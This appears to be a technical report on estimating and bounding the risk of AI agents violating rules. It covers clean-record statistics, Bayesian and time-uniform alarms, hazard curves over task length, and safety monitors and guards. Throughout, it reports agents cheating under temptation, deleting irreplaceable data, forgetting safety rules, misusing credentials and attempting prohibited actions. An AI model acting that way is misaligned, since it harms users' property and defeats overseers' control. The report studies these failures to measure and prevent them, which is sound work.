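Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw. On average, ten are flawed. If the agents have unrelated designs, at least one is almost certainly flawed, but it is practically impossible that all 1,000 are. If they are copies of one model, they share any flaw, so there is a 99% chance that none is flawed and a 1% chance that all are.

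The better arrangement depends on the harm. If losing even one archive would be intolerable, the copies are safer, because their chance of any loss is at most 1%, compared with nearly 100% for different designs. If the company could absorb ten losses but not 1,000, it should prefer different designs. However, designs from different suppliers may be prone to fail on the same requests, so their failures are unlikely to be fully independent.

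Detecting the first violation can also protect the other copies. Strigini and Wright note that a dangerous failure caused by a design fault leads to a change in every copy, or at least to extra precautions. Suppose the shared flaw causes one violation in a million episodes and the fleet completes a million episodes a day. The first violation then comes after about a day on average and probably affects one archive. A company that notices it quickly can stop the other 999 agents. But if one event, such as a particular date or a faulty software update, triggers the flaw in every copy at once, the company has no time to stop them.

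Evidence also accumulates quickly across copies, because a failure-free episode in one is evidence about the design they all share. The evidence is weaker if the copies do different work, since one customer's requests may trigger a flaw that another's never do. Strigini and Wright mention that identical systems can fail at different rates at different sites for unknown reasons.

### The rule of three

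The simplest evidence is a clean record. With a risk of $p$ per episode, the probability of $n$ clean independent episodes, about $e^{-np}$, falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3. So after $n$ clean episodes, the 95% upper limit on the risk is

$$p \le \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the risk were above the limit, a record with no violations would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. That doesn't mean the risk has a 95% probability of being below the limit. If the record contains one violation, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$.

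After a clean first day, the office agent's limit is 0.3% per episode, and after a clean year it is about one in 120,000. An agent with a risk at this lower limit would still have a 95% chance of a violation in its second year. The same is true for any period, because the limit after $n$ clean episodes is about $3/n$, and an agent with that risk would average three violations in the next $n$ episodes. To show in this way that the chance of a violation next year is at most 1%, the company would need a clean record of about 300 years. A fleet of 1,000 copies could collect as many episodes in under four months, if their work were similar enough to count as one record.

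Testing can't confirm the shares that a risk budget assigns to an old agent. Under the inverse-square schedule with a 1% budget, the risk at the end of the first year must be at most 5 in 100 trillion. The rule of three requires

$$n = \frac{3}{5 \times 10^{-14}} = 6 \times 10^{13}$$

clean episodes, or 60 trillion. One agent would need about 164 million years, and a million copies would need 164 years. The agent would also have to stay the same throughout, although the schedule requires its risk to keep falling.

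### What a clean record rules out

A company may have other reasons to think its agent is sound. Suppose it gives the agent a 99% chance of having no flaw and a 1% chance of having one that causes violations at a known rate. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that the flaw is still there after a clean record. If the flaw's rate is $r$, that chance is

$$\frac{0.01\,(1-r)^n}{0.99 + 0.01\,(1-r)^n}$$

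after $n$ clean episodes.

| Violations caused by the flaw | After a clean day | After a clean year | After ten clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 episodes | 0.00004% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.91% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 1 in a million | 1.0% | 0.70% | 0.03% |
| 1 in a billion | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

One day without a violation almost rules out the most frequent flaw, but even ten years without one is almost no evidence against the rarest. The rarest flaw hardly matters for an agent that is retired after ten years, because even if the flaw exists, it has only a 0.4% chance of causing a violation by then. If the agent runs forever, any flaw in the table that the agent has will eventually cause a violation, so its lifetime risk of a violation equals the probability that a flaw remains.

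The starting beliefs therefore matter a great deal. Suppose the company instead treats every risk between 0 and 1 as equally likely at first. After $n$ clean episodes, the probability of another $m$ is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$. After a clean year, there is an even chance of another clean year and a 9% chance of ten more. The probability of lasting forever is zero whatever the record, because these starting beliefs assign zero probability to a risk of exactly zero.

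### Conservative Bayesian inference

People can rarely defend a complete set of starting beliefs about an agent's risk, but they may be able to defend one or two statements, such as a 90% probability that the risk is below a target. *Conservative Bayesian inference* uses only such statements. It takes every set of starting beliefs consistent with them, updates each on the evidence, and reports the least favourable result.

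Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how much more testing a conservative assessment requires. To claim a 99% chance that a program will handle its next 46 demands, an assessor who thinks every failure rate equally likely needs to see it handle about 4,600 demands without a failure. If the assessor uses only the probabilities that these beliefs give to three ranges of failure rates, the number rises to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end. If the program fails once during testing, the totals rise to about 9,200 demands with the full beliefs and between 52,000 and 63,000 with only the three probabilities.

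The method limits how confident an assessor can be that a program will run forever without failing. Suppose an assessor gives a program a 90% chance of being perfect, a 9% chance of a failure rate above zero but no higher than one in a million, and a 1% chance of a higher rate. Failure-free operation can eventually rule out the higher rate. But the assessor hasn't specified how the 9% is spread across its range, and the rate might be so close to zero that no test could detect it. The assessor therefore can't defend a probability above 90/99, or about 91%, that the program will never fail, however long it has run without failure.

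Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) had also found, in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, that when an assessor states so little, the worst-case result is too pessimistic to be of much practical use. They ask the assessor to reject any starting beliefs that the method allows but that seem unreasonable. The assessor has to do this before seeing the test results, which could otherwise influence what counts as reasonable.

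*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows how much a single failure can matter. It considers a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes, and that can err by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. In the paper's illustrative example, the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor makes at most about one error in nine billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in a somewhat looser limit. A long enough record without errors can provide that confidence.

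Then the monitor makes an error after about 900 billion clean decisions. If the log records only that an error occurred, about ten billion more clean decisions restore the 95% confidence. If it also records the kind of error, the assessor needs about ten trillion. At ten decisions a second, one vehicle would take about 32,000 years to make ten trillion decisions, and a million vehicles driving continuously would take 12 days.

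A more detailed log makes the case harder because a good monitor might make one kind of error far less often than the other. In the least favourable case, the error that occurred is of the kind a good monitor hardly ever makes, so it is strong evidence of a bad monitor. If the assessor can't rule out that good monitors *never* make this kind of error, no number of clean decisions is enough. Leaving out the detail can therefore make the conclusion too optimistic.

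Salako and Muhammad (2026) also drop the assumption that errors are independent. In the least favourable case, a longer clean record then increases the assessor's confidence at first but eventually reduces it towards zero. A very long clean record can fit a bad monitor better than a good one, because a bad monitor may make its errors in clusters and work perfectly for long stretches in easy conditions, while a good monitor with a small, steady error rate should have made an error by then. Decisions made in varied conditions are therefore better evidence than the same number made in the same easy conditions.

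An intervention can also hide whether the system would have failed. If a monitor brakes and the vehicle stays safe, nobody sees what would have happened without the braking, so analysts have to reconstruct it by simulation. The same problem arises when the office agent's permission system blocks a command.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

All these methods rely on observed failures and clean episodes. With a language model, a tester can sometimes learn more from a single request by measuring the probability of a harmful response. A request that the model refuses once may still have a one in 10,000 chance of producing something dangerous each time someone sends it.

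Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict behaviour that hasn't yet appeared. They convert each request's probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out very small probabilities. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that the highest scores should follow a straight line:

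$$\log P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

The method fits this line to the ten highest test scores and extends it. For a deployment of 100,000 requests, the extended line gives the score that only one request in 100,000 should exceed.

For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues tested two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence instead of any harmful answer.

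The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. So the method can give an early warning, but a low forecast is weak evidence of safety.

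A second experiment used 100,000 sets of instructions to give a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by only five percentage points on average, but by 14 points when no set of instructions had yet made the bad option the likelier choice. Answers to such questions may also differ from what an agent does at work.

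Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response in a whole deployment. They checked these forecasts on deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. With 1,000 test episodes, that range would cover the office agent's first million episodes, which is less than three years of work. The forecasts also assume that later requests resemble the tested ones.

When harmful responses are very rare, a tester may need to sample thousands of responses to see one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of samples needed by using *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful responses more often. They sample from this version and weight each harmful response by how much less likely the original model is to produce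 it. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful response, that response counts as one thousandth of a harmful response.

The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. About 500 responses were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. It could still miss a kind of harm that the unsafe version also rarely produces. It requires access to the model's internals and relies on another model to recognize harm.

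Angell and colleagues also show how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it samples only one response per request. They sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, without any tricks to get around safety training. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response.

| Model | One response, always choosing the likeliest word | 10,000 random responses |
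|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Innocent changes of wording also had large effects. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response from about one in a million to 19%. A low risk for one version of a request is therefore weak evidence about the others. Testing many versions was more informative, and a sample of 30% of the reworded requests predicted the worst risks among the remaining 70% well. The models were small and answered single requests without a separate reasoning stage, so the figures don't show how often a current agent fails over a long task.

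When an agent uses tools, a harmless-looking answer may hide an earlier mistake, such as reading the wrong document. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) therefore scores the entire run. It uses past runs to set a risk score above which the agent must stop or ask for help. This limits the average risk that a run fails and the system accepts it anyway, provided that past and future runs are exchangeable. With $n$ past runs, the method can't certify a risk below $1/(n+1)$, even if none of them failed. A limit of one in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 past runs, and under that limit the office agent could still average one accepted failure every 100 days.

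### Alarms that are valid at all times

Operators can keep testing an agent after it starts work. An ordinary statistical test isn't valid if they repeat it every day, but a *time-uniform alarm* limits the probability of ever getting a false alarm, however often they check.

Suppose the company wants to know if the office agent's risk rises above one in 10,000 per episode. It starts with an imaginary dollar, multiplies it by 10 after each violation and by about 0.9991 after each clean episode, and raises an alarm if the total reaches $100. As long as the risk in each episode is at most one in 10,000, regardless of what happened in earlier episodes, the money doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $100 is then at most 1%, even if the agent runs forever.

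If the risk has been one in 1,000 from the start, the alarm sounds on average after three to five days, when the agent has committed three to five violations. That is a good result for misfiled emails, but it is useless for the archive, which the first violation destroys. That violation raises the money to at most $10, which is too little to trigger the alarm.

An alarm has to react to earlier signs to prevent a first irreversible violation. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* places its bets on changes in a danger score. If $\delta_t$ is the change at step $t$ and $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet, the evidence after $n$ steps is

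$$M_n = (1+\lambda_1\delta_1)(1+\lambda_2\delta_2)\cdots(1+\lambda_n\delta_n).$$

The designer keeps the bets small enough that no factor is negative. If the score doesn't rise on average, the chance that $M_n$ ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If it reaches 100, the operators have evidence that the safety certificate is wrong, but this doesn't mean that a violation is near. In tests on a robot controlled by an AI model, connecting the alarm to a prepared intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs.

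This alarm resets each episode, so its 1% limit applies to each episode separately. The office agent's operators could get ten false alarms a day on average without breaking the guarantee. They could carry evidence over between episodes, or divide the 1% among all episodes, giving each a smaller share than the last, but either choice could make the alarm slower to detect a fault that appears later.

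The guarantee also doesn't cover missed alarms, so an alarm that never sounds satisfies it. Even a sensitive alarm needs several suspicious steps to build up evidence, and a single command can delete an archive before then. Jones and colleagues suggest watching the highest probability of bad behaviour across incoming requests, which might rise before any bad response appears. That could give earlier warning of a gradual change, though not of one request unlike any before it.

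Adaptive adversaries weaken all this evidence, because they can keep searching for a rare request that causes a violation, and a clean record on ordinary requests does little to rule out such a request.

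## How often AI agents fail as they run longer

Even without an adversary, an agent's risk can change as it works. A long task leaves more room for mistakes, and a long history can make the agent overlook an instruction that still applies. A company needs to know whether the agent's hazard stays constant, falls or rises before it can use short tests to predict how the agent will do on long tasks.

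### A half-life for agents

Much of the evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple rule fitted METR's data well. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, so its 50% horizon $T$ is a half-life, and its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

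$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T}.$$

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the probability of success. Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of subtasks, failing any one fails the whole task, and agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Under this rule, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes. That is a ratio of 0.25, which is within the margin of error. People fitted the rule less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and still more than a fifth of those that took 12 hours, where a constant hazard would predict 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is the correct figure for six hours.)

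In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted the data with a *Weibull* curve, which adds a shape parameter $k$:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^k}.$$

The hazard stays constant during a task if $k$ is 1, falls if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. Hamilton estimated that $k$ was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and 0.37 for people. With $k = 0.7$, the hazard per minute drops by about 19% each time the elapsed time doubles.

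METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reports 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The 99% horizon is then

$$27\text{ hours} \times \left(\frac{\ln 0.99}{\ln 0.5}\right)^{1/k},$$

which is about 23 minutes if the hazard is constant and about 4 minutes if $k = 0.7$. The two curves agree at 27 hours and differ on either side of it:

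| Time a person needs | Success with constant hazard | Success with $k = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| 23 minutes | 99.0% | 96.5% |
| 8 hours | 81% | 74% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 54 hours | 25% | 32% |
| 270 hours | 0.1% | 3% |

For an agent that does many short tasks, the Weibull curve predicts more failures than a constant hazard does, because every new task begins at the riskiest point. A person would need 27 hours to do 405 four-minute tasks. With a constant hazard, the agent has a 50% chance of completing all 405, the same as for one 27-hour task. With the Weibull curve at $k = 0.7$, the chance is about 1.5%. If each of the office agent's 1,000 daily episodes would take a person four minutes, the constant hazard predicts about two failures a day and the Weibull curve predicts about ten.

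These figures are uncertain because METR's data contain little information about such high success rates. METR uses a *log-logistic* curve, which fits slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord slightly favours the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that nobody really knows the 99% horizons.

The gap may close quickly. METR reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued and the shape of the curve stayed the same, the 99% horizon would reach 27 hours in about 22 months with a constant hazard, or 31 months with $k = 0.7$. But even with a falling hazard of this kind, an agent working on an endless task would be certain to fail eventually, because the hazards have an infinite sum for any $k$ above zero.

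### One curve, several explanations

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that such curves can't show whether the hazard falls within a task, because they compare tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a 10% risk of failure at every step and the other half have a 1% risk. The average risk at the first step is 5.5%. By the 21st step, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, so the surviving runs are mostly on easy tasks, and their average risk is 2.2%. The hazard appears to fall, although it is constant in every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

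Zhao proves that if the curve for a mixture of tasks has a Weibull shape of 0.7, the hazard within each task can have any shape of 0.7 or more, so it could be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and mixed difficulty, the fitted shape was 0.53.

Running each task several times helps show whether the hazard is constant or rises during a task. If it is constant, an agent's chance of succeeding at a one-hour task twice equals its chance of completing one two-hour task of the same kind. The two-hour task is harder if the hazard rises, because its second hour is riskier than its first.

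Zhao applied this idea to METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of falling hazards. In an older release of the data, the results pointed to rising hazards for all five leading models. In a newer release, the main analysis pointed to rising hazards for nine of ten leading models. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people, excluding those with estimated times, the results did not point to rising hazards for any of the ten.

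This method assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is no harder than a whole one-hour task. METR's data can't show whether that is true, because each task has only one length.

### The same steps in a longer task

To test the assumption, Zhao ran four experiments and registered the main analyses in advance. A language model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and had to work through a chain of sums,

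$$x_k = a_k x_{k-1} + b_k,$$

in which every value lay between 0 and 9. The first half of each long chain was identical to a short chain. Each experiment used 100 new chains, with eight runs per chain at each length.

In the first experiment, the small open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended at step 24. When the task continued to step 48, it got those steps right in 573 runs, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. The drop was 13 to 14 points in a replication and 9.5 points in a third experiment. For a second open model, gpt-oss-20b, tested at lengths of 48 and 96, the drop was 31.5 points.

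Most of Qwen3-8B's extra errors came just before the point where the short task would have ended. With its recommended settings, the model failed on steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of cases when the task ended there and in 13.4% when it continued.

The third experiment looked for the cause. When the model had to compute only 24 values but received lists of 48 coefficients instead of 24, its accuracy fell by 11.5 points. Asking for all 48 values as well made little further difference. On gpt-oss-20b, longer lists caused about half of the total drop, and asking for more values seemed to cause about a third. (That comparison also removed a sentence from the instructions.)

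The hazard also rose during long runs, at least for some chains. In the first experiment, the chance of getting all 48 steps right was about 50 percentage points lower than it would have been if the second half had been as reliable as the first. But when Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th value and asked for the second half as a new task, the model's error rate fell back to about what it was on a short task. A company could try splitting long jobs into short episodes in the same way, as long as someone checks each result before the next episode begins.

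The experiments used two small models and one arithmetic puzzle, with no tools. They show that the same steps can become harder when the task is longer, but not that this happens when leading agents do real work.

### Failed tasks and broken rules

All these figures count failed tasks, not safety violations. If the office agent deletes the archive to free disk space and then pays an invoice as asked, the figures would still count the task as completed, despite the violation.

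*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports real cases of this kind among 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In one, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved. A safety audit of the runs flagged 65 unsafe actions. None was needed for the task, three quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk.

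The audit found 2.6 unsafe actions per 100 runs, but this figure is rough because two AI judges disagreed more about unsafe actions than about other mistakes. Many of these actions came late in long runs, when the agent was running short of working memory. This is consistent with a hazard that rises during a run, though the audit didn't measure the hazard at each step.

### Forgotten rules

Shen and colleagues tested one way the hazard of a violation could rise. In their GHOST experiment, a user gives an agent a task with a safety rule, talks about other things, and then asks it to resume the task. They built 103 scenarios involving email, money, files, devices, calendars, network requests and scripts. They ran each scenario with a short and a long conversation in between, and with and without the user restating the rule at the end, which made four conditions. Nobody attacked the agent or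 withdrew the rule.

A *GHOST event* occurs if, after a long conversation, the agent completes the task safely when the user restates the rule but unsafely when the user doesn't. Shen and colleagues ran everything five times, which gave 515 matched pairs per model. For GPT-5.5, 11.5% of the pairs were GHOST events (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.1%). The next two columns of the table show how often each model completed the task unsafely after a long conversation, and the last two show its GHOST rate without and with a guard.

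| Model | Unsafe, rule restated | Unsafe, rule not restated | GHOST rate | GHOST rate with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 12.4% | 11.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.2% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.2% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.9% | 9.7% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 0.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 31.1% | 27.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 25.0% | 8.5% | 3.3% |

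After a short conversation, GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 1.0% of runs, whether or not the user restated the rule. The unsafe rate rose only when the conversation was long and the agent had to find the rule in it. The long conversations had about 6,000 tokens, far fewer than an office agent might build up in a week. Since the experiment compared only two lengths, it can't show whether the risk keeps rising or levels off in longer conversations.

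The guard has two parts. A language model extracts each safety rule from the conversation, stores it, and shows it to the agent again when a related task comes up. A separate program checks every proposed action against the stored rules before the action takes effect. If a required step, such as asking for approval, is missing, the program adds it or blocks the action.

On Qwen3.5-4B, restoring the rules alone cut the GHOST rate from 27.8% to 3.7%, and checking actions alone cut it to 1.7%. With both parts of the guard, the rate was 1.9%, but the agent completed more tasks safely. The guard also raised the share of tasks GPT-5.5 completed safely from 76.3% to 94.0%, so it wasn't just blocking work. The guard can still fail if the language model never stores a rule or doesn't detect that the rule applies.

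Zero events in 515 pairs also doesn't rule out some risk. If the pairs were independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.6%. But they were five repetitions of the same 103 scenarios, and counting each scenario once gives a limit of 2.9%. If the office agent resumed ten such tasks a day, it would on average commit more than one violation a day at the unguarded rate of 12.4%, one every three or four days at 2.9%, and one every 17 days at 0.6%.

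### Cheating under temptation

The GHOST rates apply only to tasks in which an old rule matters. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) from Gray Swan, an AI security startup, instead measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios designed to tempt them. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The rates were much higher for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

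These rates apply to episodes that tempt the agent to cheat, and most ordinary office tasks offer little reason to do so. But even the lowest rate, 0.8%, adds up if temptation recurs. If the risk in each tempting episode is independent, an agent has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 of them. If the office agent met ten such episodes a day, it would cheat about once every 12 or 13 days at the lowest rate and about six times a day at the highest.

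Measured rates can also be too low. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how it counts models' unprompted attempts to cheat in its tests. Another language model reads each run and marks actions that break the rules or go beyond the permitted scope. Because that model may miss some, AISI treats the results as lower bounds.

### Recovery from mistakes

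A mistake may do no harm if the agent notices and repairs it in time. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of cases after a first mistake. Software-engineering agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failed tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time, because they had less feedback to help them find and confirm a repair.

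Mistakes also came in clusters. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If the chance of a mistake depended only on whether the previous step was wrong, streaks of mistakes would last 1.7 steps on average in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use. One mistake may cause the next, but mistakes may also cluster because some parts of a task are harder than others.

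Agents can take a long time to notice an error when nothing in their environment signals it. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) found that, in office-style workflows of more than 60 steps, six models noticed between 19.8% and 37.7% of their errors without a hint, after average delays of 9 to 42 steps. By then, an office agent could have sent several messages based on a wrong figure.

Agents do much better when they learn from an outside check that something is wrong, though this advantage shrinks as the work gets longer. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), agents could try again after failing a check on one part of a job. Within seven further checks, they fixed 87.9% of these failures at a workload size of 64K but only 73.0% at 1M. All five models did worse at the larger size.

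Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error that led to failure typically entered in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared in the record before the run failed, but no agent acted on it in 88% of those cases. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents often changed their next action but kept the underlying false belief, so the same problem returned.

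The sample included only failed runs, so it left out cases in which agents repaired an error and succeeded. The figures therefore describe how recovery fails but can't show how often it does. An AI model did the annotation, and nobody has yet measured how well it agrees with human readers.

Wang and colleagues judged that restoring a saved state from just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the problem lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have made the same mistake. An independent judge given the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the errors, although nobody has rerun the agents to test this.

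The same paper uses a simple model to show why recovery matters. At each step, an agent that is currently free of errors has a 3% chance of making one. While the error remains, each step carries a 5% chance of irreversible failure and a chance $r$ of repair. An agent that never repairs errors has about an 11% chance of avoiding irreversible failure for 100 steps. If $r$ is 25%, the chance is about 64%.

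But repair only delays irreversible failure, raising the average time before it happens from 53 steps to 220. The chance of lasting 1,000 steps is still only 1%.

### Stopping and overstepping

An agent that can't finish a task can also stop and ask for help. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models a run as a series of attempts. On each attempt, the agent may complete the task within its limits (with probability $s$), stop safely ($g$), or overstep its limits ($e$), or a monitor may shut the run down ($d$). Each attempt therefore ends the run with probability $h = s + g + e + d$; otherwise, the agent tries again.

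The run reaches attempt $t$ with probability $(1-h)^{t-1}$. Adding up the chances of overstepping at each of the first $K$ attempts gives

$$e + e(1-h) + \dots + e(1-h)^{K-1} = \frac{e}{h}\left[1-(1-h)^K\right].$$

With no limit on the number of attempts, the chance of ever overstepping becomes $e/h$, the share of run endings that are due to overstepping.

Suppose the office agent needs an invoice from a supplier's website, and its login fails. On each attempt, it has a 20% chance of finding a permitted way in, a 4% chance of asking a person for help, and a 1% chance of using a colleague's saved password without permission. There is no monitor. The table shows this case and three variations in which there is no permitted way in.

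| Situation | Chance of asking for help, per attempt | Chance of ever overstepping | Chance within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permitted way exists | 4% | 4% | 3.1% |
| No permitted way | 4% | 20% | 4.5% |
| No permitted way, agent never asks | 0% | 100% | 4.9% |
| No permitted way, agent asks readily | 19% | 5% | 3.4% |

In all four situations, the agent is equally likely to misuse the password on any one attempt, yet its chance of ever doing so ranges from 4% to 100%. An impossible task is more dangerous because the run can no longer end in success. Asking for help or limiting retries removes most of the added risk. After five attempts, the situations differ little because the agent has had few chances to misuse the password.

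One experiment that Bouke cites suggests that giving a model the option to stop can greatly reduce cheating. The experiment gave models coding tasks they could pass only by cheating. Letting GPT-5 flag a task for a person reduced its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. The published figures don't show whether GPT-5 simply flagged tasks it would otherwise have cheated on, or whether having the option also made it less inclined to cheat.

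How often an agent fails also depends on its surroundings. Bouke writes $e = ab$, where $a$ is the chance that the agent tries something forbidden and $b$ is the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. Halving either number halves $e$. In another study that Bouke cites, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs but succeeded in 41%, so their surroundings prevented success in about half of the runs with attempts.

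An agent that stops one task goes on to others, so $e/h$ is its risk per episode, not over its lifetime. If one such login fails every day, a 5% chance of overstepping per task means one misused password every 20 days on average. The formula assumes that the chances stay the same from one attempt to the next. If an agent becomes more likely to overstep after several failures, a test with few attempts can make it look safer than it is.

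### The missing data

Bouke checked whether published records contain the numbers that this model needs, using 22 incidents and 102 evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026. In 20 of the incidents, the environment let an action outside the agent's limits take effect. In 13, the agent carried on instead of stopping, and in one it tried repeatedly to give up, but its stop command didn't work. In at least six incidents, the agent couldn't complete its task within its limits, and nine reports didn't make clear whether it could.

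In a blind second reading of the incident reports, the second reader agreed with the first on this last point in only 55% of cases, mostly because one inferred an answer where the other recorded it as unknown. One developer's figures support the idea that impossible tasks are dangerous. Tasks that no model had ever solved were about 47 times as likely as other tasks to be involved in unauthorized coordination among its agents.

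The evaluations had other gaps:

- 87 recorded whether the agent overstepped its limits or broke the task's specification, but only 20 of these also counted a safe stop as a separate outcome.
- 79 didn't separate running out of attempts from other failures.
- 79 didn't distinguish attempts that the surroundings blocked from those that succeeded.
- 90 didn't say whether the agent knew how many attempts it had.

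They also defined an attempt in 17 different ways, from a single tool call to a minute of running time, and none released all the data needed to estimate the model's probabilities.

The gaps matter because very different agents can have the same measured rate. Suppose a test allows ten attempts per run, and 9% of runs end in overstepping. For one agent, half of the remaining runs might end at each attempt, with 9% of those endings being oversteps. Allowing more attempts would hardly change its result. For another, only 2% of the remaining runs might end at each attempt, with half of those endings being oversteps. With no limit on attempts, that agent would overstep in 50% of runs. A log of how many runs were still going at each attempt, and how each one ended, would distinguish the two agents.

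## Which guarantee suits which AI agent

Most companies don't have logs that detailed, so they have to choose a guarantee mostly from what they know about the agent's job and how it runs. It helps to know whether anyone can undo the harm, whether the agent resets between episodes, how many copies run, and whether the agent keeps learning.

### What the four questions decide

If someone can undo the harm, the company can count violations and limit their rate. Otherwise it has to limit the chance that any violation ever happens. Whether harm can be undone depends on when someone finds the mistake as well as on the action itself. A misfiled email is easy to move back, but if it announced a court deadline and nobody finds it until the deadline has passed, the harm is permanent.

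Resets affect whether test results carry over to real work. An agent that starts every episode with an empty memory is in the same condition at work as it was in the test. One that keeps its history may stop following old rules, as happened in the GHOST experiment. But a reset clears only the agent's memory, so it doesn't restore a deleted file.

A customer may care about only one copy of the agent, but the supplier's exposure depends on the number of copies, so the supplier needs a limit that covers all of them.

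Learning determines how long evidence stays valid. If the agent changes every night, last month's clean record is evidence about a different agent.

The right guarantee can differ between actions of the same agent. The office agent can misfile an email, overpay a supplier or wipe the archive, so the company should choose a guarantee for each kind of violation. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies airliners, treats failures this way. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) lowers the permitted probability of a failure as the harm gets worse. A minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, may have a probability of about one in 1,000 per flight hour. For a catastrophic failure, which kills two or more people and usually destroys the airplane, the limit is about one in a billion per flight hour.

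### Errors that people can repair

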